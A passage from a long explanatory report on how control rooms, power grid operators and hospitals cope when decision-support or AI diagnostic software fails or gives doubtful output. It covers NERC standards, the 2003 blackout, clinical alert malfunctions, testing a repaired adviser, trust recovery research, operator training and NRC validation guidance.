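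| Available | No solution | Use the regional coordinator's tools, or run separate studies based on current data |
| Partly lost | Producing solutions | Let the state estimator fill gaps, and get missing readings from colleagues or neighbours if necessary |
| Partly lost | No solution | Use the coordinator's tools or separate studies, with readings supplied by people |
| Completely lost | Unavailable | Use the coordinator's tools, alert local staff who may have to go to critical substations, and update separate studies as far as possible |

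In the last state, the company may post people at chosen sites to read the instruments and report what they see. The guidance calls them "human RTUs", after the remote terminal units that normally send the readings.

Borrowing the coordinator's tools works only if they are running and represent the company's part of the grid accurately. The companies must also agree on the arrangement beforehand. ReliabilityFirst's *Real-time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021) advises companies to define what they expect a neighbour to do after a call for help, and to check that the neighbour understands. A request such as "Please watch our area" could mean anything from looking at a few alarms to performing the whole assessment.

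### Assessing the grid without the usual software

Operators can do part of a contingency analysis with simple arithmetic. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines, and engineers can calculate in advance what share each line will pick up. This share is called a distribution factor:

flow on line A after losing line B = present flow on A + factor × present flow on B

Suppose line A carries 400 MW and has a limit of 600 MW, line B carries 500 MW, and the factor is 0.3. Losing line B would raise the flow on A to 400 + 0.3 × 500 = 550 MW, which is within the limit.

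The factor holds only for a particular arrangement of the grid. If a third line is already out of service, the factor might rise to 0.45, and losing B would bring A to 625 MW. An operator using the old factor would expect A to have 50 MW to spare after losing B, when it would actually be overloaded by 25 MW. NERC therefore expects companies that use such factors, or limits from earlier studies, to have a process for updating them as conditions change.

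The guidance also permits a simpler backup. If the grid hasn't changed significantly, operators may be able to rely on the last good analysis. The company must define how long they may do this and what counts as a significant change. However, operators need reliable measurements to know whether the grid has changed. If some of the data is lost, they could keep using an old analysis after a change they can't see has made it wrong.

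The 30-minute limit still applies if a company loses its whole energy management system, which includes its monitoring, control and analysis software. A separate standard allows the company two hours to bring its backup capability fully into operation. If the operators completed an assessment at 14:00 and the system failed at 14:10, the transition could last until 16:10. They could therefore have to complete four more assessments, by 14:30, 15:00, 15:30 and 16:00, before the backup is ready.

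In NERC's *Comments Received 2014-03 TOP IRO* (2014), at least one company objected to the 30-minute limit as too demanding. It proposed allowing two hours to regain the ability to perform assessments after losing the energy management system, the same time companies get to recover from an evacuation. The standard kept the 30 minutes. That seems right for a grid that can change quickly, because a second failure could happen before the computers are restored. But the quality of the manual assessment also matters, since operators could meet the time limit with a poor assessment that misses the dangerous contingency.

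Operators also need to decide when to stop waiting for the software to recover. ReliabilityFirst suggests starting the alternative plan after a fixed time, such as 10 or 15 minutes, along with assigned roles, training and drills. A fixed time spares operators from deciding every few minutes whether the next run might succeed. If the time is counted from the last good result, operators who wait 15 minutes have another 15 for the assessment. A company whose staff need 20 minutes for it would have to start within 10.

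TOP-001 contains two other rules that a procedure writer could copy. Companies must give their system operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools, so a technician can't take the software down for routine work without the consent of the people using it. When two system operating limits differ, the company must operate to the stricter one, so operators can keep the grid within safe limits before they find out which calculation was wrong.

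### When the grid software gives a doubtful answer

The five states in the guidance depend mainly on whether the software produces a solution, and none of them describes software that produces a wrong one. A second standard, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (TOP-010), partly covers this case.

Under Requirement R1, each transmission company must have criteria for judging the quality of its measurements, a way of showing that quality to operators, and actions to take when poor data affect the assessment. A reading might fail the criteria because it is out of range, hasn't updated in time or is a manual entry that overrides the sensor. The actions could include changing the data source or entering a value by hand. The procedure must also make clear which data affect the assessment, so that staff don't lose time investigating readings that don't affect it.

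Requirement R3 applies the same three-part approach to the analysis itself. The criteria might include whether the calculation converges (its repeated steps settle on a solution) or how far its results differ from live measurements. If the state estimator calculates 420 MW on a line whose meter shows 300 MW, operators know that the meter, the network model or another input is wrong. The standard doesn't say how large a mismatch is acceptable, so each company has to set its own limit.

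These criteria don't transfer easily to the diagnostic adviser. A grid calculation that can't reconcile its inputs may fail to converge, so operators at least know that something is wrong. A trained model usually produces a ranking whatever its inputs. Operators also can't check a diagnosis such as "leaking heat exchanger" against a meter, as they can a calculated power flow.

Under Requirement R4, companies must have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. Such a failure left FirstEnergy's operators without alarms before the 2003 blackout. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives the example of a heartbeat monitor, which checks for a regular signal from the processor and alerts operators when the signal stops. The monitor may be part of the same software, but it must keep working if the alarm processor stalls. Regional coordinators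 have the same duty under NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)*.

A processor that dropped one alarm in ten could still send its signal on time. To catch that fault, a company would need to send a known alarm through the system, in a test like the adviser's start-of-shift test.

The 2017 guidance, however, accepts the absence of an "unavailable" alarm as possible evidence, for compliance purposes, that the state estimator or contingency analysis was available. This is reasonable when something independently checks the alarm. Otherwise, a broken alarm produces the same record as a working estimator, and the company could document the estimator as available for half an hour when it had actually failed.

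### Hospitals

In a hospital, decision support often runs inside the electronic health record. It warns of drug interactions, reminds staff about overdue tests or estimates a patient's risk of deterioration. If the whole record goes down, staff lose these aids along with the notes and orders.

Hospitals plan for computer downtime with the SAFER Guides, self-assessment guides that the US health department revised in 2025. The contingency planning guide covers measures such as paper forms for essential functions, backup copies of patient data, communication that doesn't depend on the failed computers, and staff training. Doctors can keep prescribing on paper, but a paper form can't warn them about a drug interaction, so the hospital also needs a substitute for that check, such as a pharmacist who reviews each high-risk order.

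Paper forms help little when decision support malfunctions but the electronic record keeps working, because nobody declares a downtime. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. In one case, an alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. When the hospital's internal code for the drug changed, nobody updated the alert.

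The alert gradually became rarer as new patients received the new code, but it continued to appear for patients whose records still had the old one. The fault went undetected for more than three years, until someone noticed it during a demonstration. Most patients don't need the reminder, so a doctor who didn't see it had no reason to suspect a fault. Comparing each week's alerts with the previous week's could also have missed such a slow decline, but a comparison with the same month a year earlier would have been more likely to catch it.

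In the other three cases, an accidental edit stopped reminders about lead tests for children, a software upgrade caused many spurious alerts, and a fault in an external drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one. In an accompanying survey of chief medical information officers, 93 per cent of those who replied had seen at least one malfunction, and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. The survey was small, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply, so these figures are rough at best.

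In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a predictive model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's committee for clinical AI made the decision. The model was a widely sold one from the software company Epic. According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was producing spurious alerts.

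*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each hospital group's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent, so the number of alerts per patient rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level (1.43 ÷ 0.65). The additional alerts weren't necessarily wrong, because the remaining patients were probably sicker, but nurses and doctors who were already under strain had to respond to them.

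The model was running as designed, so a procedure triggered by a blank screen or an error message would not have applied. The hospital could act because it had a committee with the authority to withdraw a working product. Clinicians then had to recognise sepsis without the model, as they had before it was introduced.

### Complete outages and doubtful output compared

The comparison below covers EDST rather than the oceanic system, and the hospital column combines the planning guide with the Michigan case.

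| | Air traffic control | Power grids | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that something is wrong | The tool stops, or managers report a fault that may affect alerts | No solution, poor data or analysis quality, or a failed alarm processor | The record is unavailable, or staff notice unusual alerts |
| Who acts | Controllers, with supervisors and managers | Grid operators, with the coordinator and neighbours | Ward staff in a downtime; a committee in the Michigan case |
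| Backup | Paper strips and the controllers' own search for conflicts | Other control rooms' tools, separate studies and readings by phone | Paper forms, backup data and clinical judgement |
| Time limit | Strips 20 minutes before a planned outage; none given for an unplanned one | A new assessment every 30 minutes | Left to local policy |
| Complete outage | Covered | Covered | Covered by downtime planning |
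| Running but doubtful | Covered by warnings and permission to continue | Covered by required quality criteria and actions | Depends on local monitoring and governance |

Power grids have the most complete written procedures for doubtful output, because each company must define poor quality in advance and decide how to respond to it. Air traffic controllers at least know that they may keep using a degraded tool, but the FAA gives them little help in deciding how much to rely on each alert. Hospital downtime plans deal mainly with loss of the patient record, but the Michigan committee faced a different problem.

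A committee is also too slow for the process plant during an alarm burst, so the crew hides the ranking at once. A group that includes engineers and the vendor can decide later whether to withdraw the adviser for weeks.

The plant would still need a quality test like the grid's comparison of calculated and measured flows. The adviser could show which readings each possible cause should produce. If it ranks a leak first, and a leak of the suspected size should lower the tank level by 4 per cent in ten minutes, operators can check the level on an independent gauge. A steady level would immediately count against the ranking, so operators would not have to wait months for technicians to confirm enough cases. Engineers would have to supply the expected readings from a process model or past faults, because a faulty adviser's own figures would be of little use for checking it.

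## Returning the system to service

Suppose a technician replaces the drifting level sensor on the second day of the outage and the diagnostic adviser's rankings look sensible again. Someone must still decide whether the crew may rely on them, because restoration has its own risks. The adviser has no record of what happened while it was off. Someone has to enter the crew's paper notes and may make mistakes, so the adviser's record of the plant may differ from the crew's understanding. The crew also has to change how it works for the second time in a few days.

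The Midwest ISO's trouble with its state estimator on the day of the 2003 blackout was largely a restoration problem. The fault appeared at about 12:15. An analyst fixed it and had good results again by 13:07, but left the automatic runs off. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, nobody noticed this until about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, at 14:02, and the estimator failed again because it had no automatic link to that line's status. At 15:09 an engineer named this line as the likely cause, but the operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer kept working on that assumption for 20 minutes, until the operator called a neighbouring coordinator. The tools were fully restored at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade of failures began.

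The original fault caused only 52 minutes of the nearly four-hour outage. If the automatic runs had been on, the estimator would probably have failed within minutes of the 14:02 trip, and the search for the second fault could have started half an hour earlier.

### Cause, data and settings

Technicians should confirm the cause before restarting the system, because a restart can clear the symptoms and leave the fault in place. When FirstEnergy's main alarm server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup computer, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and the startup diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running. The alarms were still frozen, but the diagnostics did not check whether the program was producing them.

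The system then needs its data and context back. *Degradation and Recovery* points out that a restarted AI agent has an empty context, and proposes rebuilding it from periodic checkpoints and stored summaries. But a copy made after the fault began may restore the fault too, as FirstEnergy's backup illustrates. After a silent failure, the last sound copy may be weeks old, and staff have to add everything that has happened since.

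Much of what the crew did during the outage is recorded on paper. Suppose they bypassed a heat exchanger at 03:00 and wrote it in the log. If nobody enters the bypass into the system, the AI adviser may interpret the missing flow as a blockage. Outdated information that survives the restart can also mislead it. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical port whose AI keeps favouring a crane for its past reliability and ignores recent wear. This example is a design concern, not a finding. Checking the adviser's equipment list against the plant, item by item, would deal with both problems.

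When the adviser and the crew disagree, neither should be assumed right. The Midwest ISO operator was wrong about the line, and a phone call to someone with direct knowledge settled the question. In the process plant, someone can check the valve in person.

Troubleshooting also leaves temporary changes in place, such as a disabled trigger, a muted alert or a widened threshold. The technician should write down each change when making it, and a second person should check that all of them have been undone. They should also compare the model version with the one in use before the failure, since a restart may have loaded a newer one.

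### The parallel run

The adviser next runs in parallel, processing real data while the crew continues to work without it. Engineers see its rankings on a screen outside the control room and compare them with the crew's diagnoses and, once technicians have found the real causes, with those too. The crew shouldn't see the rankings, because operators might adopt them, and agreement would then not be evidence that the adviser was right.

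How many clean cases are enough? If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the error rate at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if n is above 30. The table gives exact limits because the rule is too rough for the smaller numbers.

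| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Time to collect them at one alarm burst a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5 weeks |
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |

The sample procedure allows 72 hours at full feed without the adviser, and the plant will probably have no alarm bursts in that time. So nearly all the cases must be recorded bursts that engineers play through the repaired system.

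The 3/n rule suits errors that a sound repair should eliminate entirely, such as a ranking that differs from the one the same model gave for the same recorded burst before the failure. Accuracy needs a different test. A healthy adviser that is right 94 per cent of the time would get through 60 cases without a wrong ranking only about 2 per cent of the time (0.94⁶⁰ ≈ 0.024), so a plant that demanded 60 correct diagnoses would almost always reject it. Engineers have to count the wrong rankings instead and accept a wider limit. Three wrong in 60 is about what a healthy adviser would produce, but that result is also consistent with an error rate of up to about 12 per cent.

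### Cases unlike the one that failed

The calculation treats every case as equally informative about the repair, which is rarely true. Suppose only five of the 60 recorded bursts depend on the level sensor. The adviser would have ranked the other 55 correctly even with the sensor still drifting, so only five cases test the repair, and the upper limit for bursts of that kind is 45 per cent. Engineers would do better to collect every recording in which the level matters and to test the new sensor against a separate gauge. If an overload caused the failure, they need to replay bursts at full data rate, because a month of quiet running would add almost no evidence.

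Cases can also repeat one another, so 60 excerpts cut from 10 bursts are closer to 10 independent cases than to 60. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines the general question of whether assuming independence makes reliability claims too optimistic, and it surely does for excerpts from the same burst.

### A retrained or replaced model

Replacing a sensor leaves the model unchanged, so its past record is still evidence of how well it performs. A retrained or new model may perform differently, even though the screen looks the same. It may rank leaks better and pump faults worse, for example. Engineers should test it on all the recorded cases, including those the old model got right, except any that the developers used for retraining. Operators learned when to doubt the ranking by using the old model, so what they learned may no longer apply.

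It is tempting to argue that the new model must be at least as good as the old one, since the developers fixed a known fault. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such a belief is worth for safety software, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. In their simplest case, the assessor knows the old system's failure rate a and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. A conservative assessor must allow for a new system that always fails if this belief is wrong:

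worst-case expected failure rate = c × a + (1 − c) × 1

If the old error rate was 6 per cent and operators are 90 per cent confident that the model has improved, the upper bound on the new error rate is 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1, or 15.4 per cent. Complete confidence would lower the bound only to 6 per cent. The bound is extreme because it allows for an adviser that is always wrong, which a handful of tests would expose. But without tests, believing that the model has improved does not justify claiming an error rate below the old one.

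Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who starts from the old system's reliability estimate can be too optimistic about the new system after testing, even if the new one is certainly better, because a better system may have rarer faults that tests are less likely to find. Suppose the old system either never failed or failed in 10 per cent of cases, while the new one either never fails or fails in 1 per cent. Sixty test cases without a failure would practically rule out a 10 per cent failure rate, but a system with a 1 per cent rate would pass all 60 more than half the time.

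### Approval, and when to wait

In the sample procedure, the technician signs off on the checks and the shift supervisor decides when to return the adviser to service. That is enough after a sensor repair, but a new model should also need approval from the engineers who set the adviser's permitted uses, because their failure analysis and time estimates were for the old model.

The supervisor should normally refuse a restart during a disturbance. At 15:42 on the day of the blackout, a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff that the alarms were dead. They discussed a cold reboot, a complete restart, which later proved to be the only fix. They decided against it because the grid was in a precarious state, the restart might take a long time, and the operators would have had even fewer functions in the meantime. The decision seems right, since operators who know that their alarms are dead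 can still search the screens by hand. Even the lesser restart that the staff attempted disrupted service. Both servers were down from 15:46 to 15:59, and screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds may have taken up to 59.

Restarting the adviser during a disturbance also leaves no time for a comparison, and it makes the crew change its method just when it has formed its own picture of the plant. Technicians could reasonably restart the adviser during an alarm burst only if it ran on equipment the crew wasn't using and its ranking stayed hidden. Some disturbances, such as the aftermath of a storm on a power grid, last for days, and waiting for them to end may do more harm than restarting. In that case, the next best time is a lull with extra staff on shift.

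Before the ranking reappears, the crew should hear what failed, what has changed, and which cases the tests did and did not cover. For the next ten bursts, say, one operator could diagnose without looking at the ranking, and the third person could stay in the control room. Ten bursts are too few to establish the error rate, as the table shows, but the second diagnosis protects the plant if the repair hasn't worked.

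The plant should require this extra monitoring, because operators' vigilance is likely to fade. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it.

### How fast reliance returns

Research on trust after a fault began with conventional process control. In 1992, Lee and Moray used time-series analysis to describe how operators' trust changes. They proposed that operators choose between manual and automatic control based on their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. A model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained 61 to 87 per cent of the variation in how much people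 used the three automatic controllers.

These controllers controlled the plant directly, so the findings may not fully apply to systems that only give advice. If they do, operators will respond differently to the same repair. Someone who has never diagnosed a fault by hand may start using the adviser again at once, while an experienced operator who has just handled two bursts without it may not use it for weeks.

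Recent experiments suggest that reliance on AI advice, meaning how far people follow it, can recover quickly after an error. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after seeing an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. An adviser that fails after years of good service resembles the late-error condition, so a crew may hardly reduce its reliance. But these were isolated errors by an otherwise accurate algorithm, not a lasting fault followed by a repair.

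Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a planning task run in four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics staff who had used an AI tool for several years. People grew more tolerant of errors as they became familiar with a system. Kahr warns that the resulting recovery of trust "may not always be appropriate".

*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a failure and repair. Its 300 participants identified shapes or animals with a simulated AI that was right in 80 per cent of the first ten cases, 20 per cent of the next ten and 80 per cent of the last ten. Average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Trust recovered only partly when the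 AI improved without an announcement. Participants who were told that the model had been updated ended with more trust than they started with, and about 0.7 points more than those who were not told, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups.

So people can rely on a system too little or too much after the same repair, depending on what they hear about it. The participants were online volunteers who spent about 14 minutes on the task, and a trust rating has no correct value to compare it with. Still, "the vendor has updated the model" looks like a poor way to tell a crew about a repair, because it can raise trust without giving any evidence of accuracy. "It ranked 57 of 60 recorded bursts correctly, five of which involved the level sensor" gives the crew evidence they can use to judge the system's accuracy.

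Participants were also more likely to agree with the AI about an unfamiliar shape if it had got the preceding familiar shape right, with odds 1.62 times as high. A control-room crew might likewise see the restored system handle a routine pump trip and then trust it with a rare leak, even though the pump trip didn't test the repair.

Researchers have studied apologies and promises more, mainly with robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology with a sad face restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in one task and 38 per cent in another. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites findings that such messages lose their effect with repeated failures, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than simpler attempts at repair do. The results are mixed overall, and *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) argues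 that the field has lacked a theory to explain them.

The timing of an apology or promise can strongly affect whether people follow a system after it has made a mistake. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot made a mistake and later offered to lead people to an exit in a simulated emergency. If the robot apologised or made a promise straight after the mistake, 40 per cent of people followed it, compared with 79 per cent if it gave the same message during the emergency. The later message made people more willing to follow the robot but did not make it any better at finding the exit. A plant should therefore tell operators about the repair before the adviser returns to service, and keep reassuring messages off the screen during an alarm burst.

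## Training operators and testing the procedure

A crew may go years without needing the procedure. Suppose the plant has one alarm burst a week and five crews share the shifts, so each crew handles about ten bursts a year. If the adviser is out of service 2 per cent of the time, a crew will face a burst without it about once every five years. That is too rare for operators to learn from experience how to manage without the adviser, so the plant has to arrange practice. It should also test the procedure before a crew depends on it.

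### Seven aims and an exercise for each

Guideline B.5.5 of NUREG-0700 lists seven aims for operator training. The table turns each one into an exercise on the process plant's simulator.

| What operators should be able to do | Exercise with the diagnostic adviser |
|---|---|
| Understand how and why the system can degrade or fail | The instructor names a fault, such as frozen data or a drifting sensor. Operators sketch what the adviser will show, then see it. |
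| Know what a failure does to the displays and to their own work | The level sensor fails. Operators mark every trend, ranking and procedure step that depends on it. |
| Notice failures by monitoring the system | During an exercise about something else, the instructor freezes the ranking and times how long the crew takes to notice. |
| Carry out recovery and compensatory actions | With the adviser off, the crew calls in a third person, logs the ten trends and cuts the feed. |
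| Decide when to override the system | Operators see 20 rankings, some wrong and some correct but surprising, and decide whether to use or hide each one. |
| Move to the backup and return | The adviser stops halfway through a diagnosis and the crew finishes with the red binder. After the repair, the crew enters what it did in the meantime. |
| Understand how crew roles change | The crew handles one burst with only two people and another with the shift supervisor out of the room. |

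The override exercise needs correct rankings as well as wrong ones, or operators may learn to press HIDE RANKING whenever an instructor is watching. It also needs a much higher share of wrong rankings than operators will see in the plant, since a healthy adviser would get only about one in 20 wrong. But if half the rankings in training are wrong, operators may go back to the control room expecting the same and overrule a healthy adviser much too often. The instructor should therefore finish by telling operators the adviser's real accuracy.

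The NRC recommends simulator practice with different failures, in addition to classroom and on-the-job training. Its guideline doesn't specify how often crews should practise or how well they must perform.

### How often to practise

The most useful evidence on practice comes from pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control skills were mostly intact, even when the pilots said they seldom practised them. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said their minds wandered more while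 the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

When the adviser fails, operators lose its help with diagnosis. A drill in which the crew presses a button and opens a binder would mostly practise the skills least likely to fade. Crews need to practise diagnosing an unfamiliar burst from the alarm list and trends, through to a confirmed cause.

A single test of sixteen pilots can't measure how fast a skill declines, but a 1998 meta-analysis of 53 articles, by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, gives a rough estimate. The average loss grew from about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training to about 1.4 after more than a year without practice, and it was larger for mental tasks than for physical ones. This suggests that operators should practice diagnosis more than once a year, but the studies covered very different tasks, so the plant should measure how fast its own crews'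 skills decline.

The specimen procedure gives a crew 15 minutes from the first alarm to confirm a cause. Suppose the average crew needs 12 minutes straight after training, 13 after three months and 15 after six. If crews practised every six months, the average crew would have no time to spare by the end of the interval, and slower crews would miss the deadline. On these invented figures, the plant should schedule practice every three months.

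### How far to vary the failure

Frequent practice may achieve little if operators always practise the failure in the same form. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies they had all trained for: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When an emergency came in the form familiar from training, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot, which a test using only the familiar form would not have revealed.

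Annemarie Landman and colleagues compared two ways of training pilots in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). One group practised control problems in an unpredictable and varied way, and the other practised them predictably. The group with unpredictable, varied training later applied what it had learned to a surprise problem more successfully.

Two experiments on process control studied failures of the aid itself, using conventional simulated aids rather than AI. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage faults with an aid that diagnosed the faults. Participants who saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who didn't. But this experience wasn't enough to stop people following a wrong diagnosis.

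In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. They tested everyone a week later. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. The training had also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the three-hour test.

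Practice with a blank screen probably won't prepare a crew for a wrong ranking. Instructors should include both failures, vary when the failure happens and which plant fault accompanies it, and sometimes let the adviser work perfectly. They don't need to simulate every fault, because the page gives the same response to many of them. Since exposure alone didn't prevent errors, the page should keep its rule that two readings from different sensors must confirm a cause.

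### A test of the complete system

Validation tests whether the crew, their training, the displays and the procedure work together. Under Guideline B.5.6, applicants should include significant degradations in integrated system validation, in which crews use the complete system in realistic simulated events. A degradation is significant if it could affect the displays or controls that operators use for important actions. Applicants decide how to design the test.

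For the adviser, a sound test would combine three kinds of failure with a steady plant and with an alarm burst. These are the responses the specimen procedure calls for:

| Failure | Steady plant | Alarm burst |
|---|---|---|
| Partial: each ranking takes four minutes | The start-of-shift test shows the delay. The crew hides the ranking and calls the technician. | The crew hides the ranking when it is a minute late and diagnoses by hand. |
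| Silent: a drifting level sensor pushes a leak to the top | The level trend disagrees with a separate gauge. The crew checks which is right and tells the technician. | The real fault is a stuck valve. The crew sees that a leak doesn't fit the temperatures, hides the ranking and diagnoses by hand. |
| Complete: the adviser's screen goes blank | The crew calls the technician and starts the trend log. | The crew notes the time and diagnoses by hand. |

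The silent failure in a steady plant is the hardest to notice. The system shows no ranking for operators to question, and the start-of-shift test will pass because it replays recorded readings. If most crews miss the failure, the plant needs to compare the two level readings automatically rather than rely on operators to be more vigilant.

The adviser should work correctly in two more runs, one with the plant steady and one during a burst in which the correct ranking looks odd. Without these runs, a crew could get a perfect score by hiding the adviser every time.

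The test crews should be ordinary crews who had no part in writing the procedure, and nobody should tell them that the adviser may fail. Testers should also vary the order of the runs between crews, since people who have just seen a blank screen will be suspicious for the rest of the day. If each run takes 45 minutes and is followed by half an hour of discussion, eight runs take ten hours, or about two days per crew.

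Testers need at least three measures:

- Detection time runs from the start of the failure to the first remark or action that shows someone has noticed. Crews that never notice must stay in the results. If three crews take 3, 5 and 6 minutes and two never notice, an average of 4.7 minutes hides the most important finding.
- Correct choice of use means that the crew used, checked or hid the adviser as the engineers had decided before the run.
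- Task success means keeping the pressure below its limit. In the 2015 follow-up to *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues warned that nuclear operators are so well trained that they rarely let the plant cross a limit, so a pass or fail says little. They proposed comparing key plant readings before and after the fault. Here, testers could record the highest pressure as well.

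Keeping the measures separate shows what to change. If crews notice too late, the display probably needs work. If they notice but go on using the ranking, the fault is more likely in the page or the training. If they do everything right and still run out of time, they need more people or an earlier feed cut.

Ulrich and colleagues also planned to freeze the simulator and ask operators what they knew about the plant. Crews are used to this from training. In a silent-failure run, a question about the tank level could reveal the fault, so testers should save it for the end.

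Few plants can spare many crews for these tests. If five crews all succeed in one of the runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, by the same calculation as for five clean cases after a repair. Validation with so few crews can expose a bad procedure, but it can't show that a procedure is reliable.

### The Idaho simulator studies

The best-documented trials of a diagnostic aid with licensed crews took place at Idaho National Laboratory, which had developed the prototype. *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) describes two studies on a full-scale control-room simulator. Two crews took part in August 2016 and a third in August 2017. Each crew had three operators, and all came from the same utility.

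In 2016, each crew handled a loss of letdown, the flow that draws coolant out of the reactor system for purification, on three control boards: a copy of their existing board, a digital board and a board with the support system. A failed temperature controller caused the loss each time, but it failed in a slightly different way when the support system was present. Even with identical faults, differences between the boards would have been hard to interpret, because a crew that meets much the same fault three times learns from the first two.

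In 2017, live diagnosis software from Argonne National Laboratory monitored the simulated plant. It detected a small coolant leak within 18 seconds, while the ordinary alarms would not have sounded for 26 minutes. It could not pinpoint the fault or distinguish a break from a blockage. In another scenario, a pump seal leaked too little to set off any alarm, and the crew diagnosed it within two minutes with the system's help. The operators also tried a simpler version for the turbine controls, which could replace a false sensor reading with an estimate and notify them of the change.

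These results show what such an aid might add when it works. The scenarios that Ulrich and colleagues describe included broken equipment and false sensor readings, but the aid itself never failed. It did not stop in the middle of an event or highlight the wrong component with no sign of uncertainty.

The operators pointed out that a wrong diagnosis could draw their attention away from the real cause, and they asked for a backup input device in case a touchscreen failed. Ulrich and colleagues reply that operators can quickly dismiss a warning, and that the display helps them judge whether it is valid by showing the suspect component among its neighbours. This design is sensible, but without a run in which the warning is wrong, they can only predict what operators would do.

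The studies also measured less than Ulrich and colleagues had planned in 2015. The plan included scores for workload, trust and situation awareness, along with expert ratings of performance. They relied mainly on discussions and on operators thinking aloud instead, because they considered performance figures from so few people to be of limited validity. That concern is fair when comparing averages, but even one crew following a wrong diagnosis to the end would have been a useful finding. They could have tested for this with one more simulator scenario.

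### Scaling the review to the reactor

Regulators can't observe every possible test. NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026) describes how agency staff should fit a review to a new reactor. It mainly addresses applications under Part 53, a licensing framework for many kinds of reactor. Some of these designs may need few operators on site, or none whose actions the safety analysis relies on.

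The reviewer works through five steps:

1. Describe the plant, how people will run it and which human actions matter for safety.
2. Pick out the features that may need review, guided by risk and by how little operating experience exists.
3. Select the applicant's design activities that matter most for those features, such as task analysis or validation.
4. Choose the standards to judge them by.
5. Assemble a plan with methods, staff and dates, which may include watching the applicant's validation tests in person.

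Automation failures are among the features a reviewer might pick. For reactors that largely run themselves, the NRC wants applicants to examine which human actions a failure would require, and what displays, procedures and training those actions need. When a crew runs several reactors from one control room, reviewers should check that the safety analysis covers the loss of a workstation that serves more than one unit. Such a crew also faces more frequent disturbances. If each reactor has one a year, a site with 12 reactors averages one a month.

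This selective approach seems reasonable, because a full review of a small reactor that is safe without human action would waste effort. Every plan for an operating licence under Part 53 should normally cover how the applicant divides work between people and machines, the staffing plan and the search for important human actions. But validation with a failed adviser is included only if a reviewer selects it, so an applicant who describes the adviser as a convenience might never have to show what crews do without it. Reviewers could guard against this by asking whether any credited action takes longer when the adviser is off.

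### Regular work without the aid

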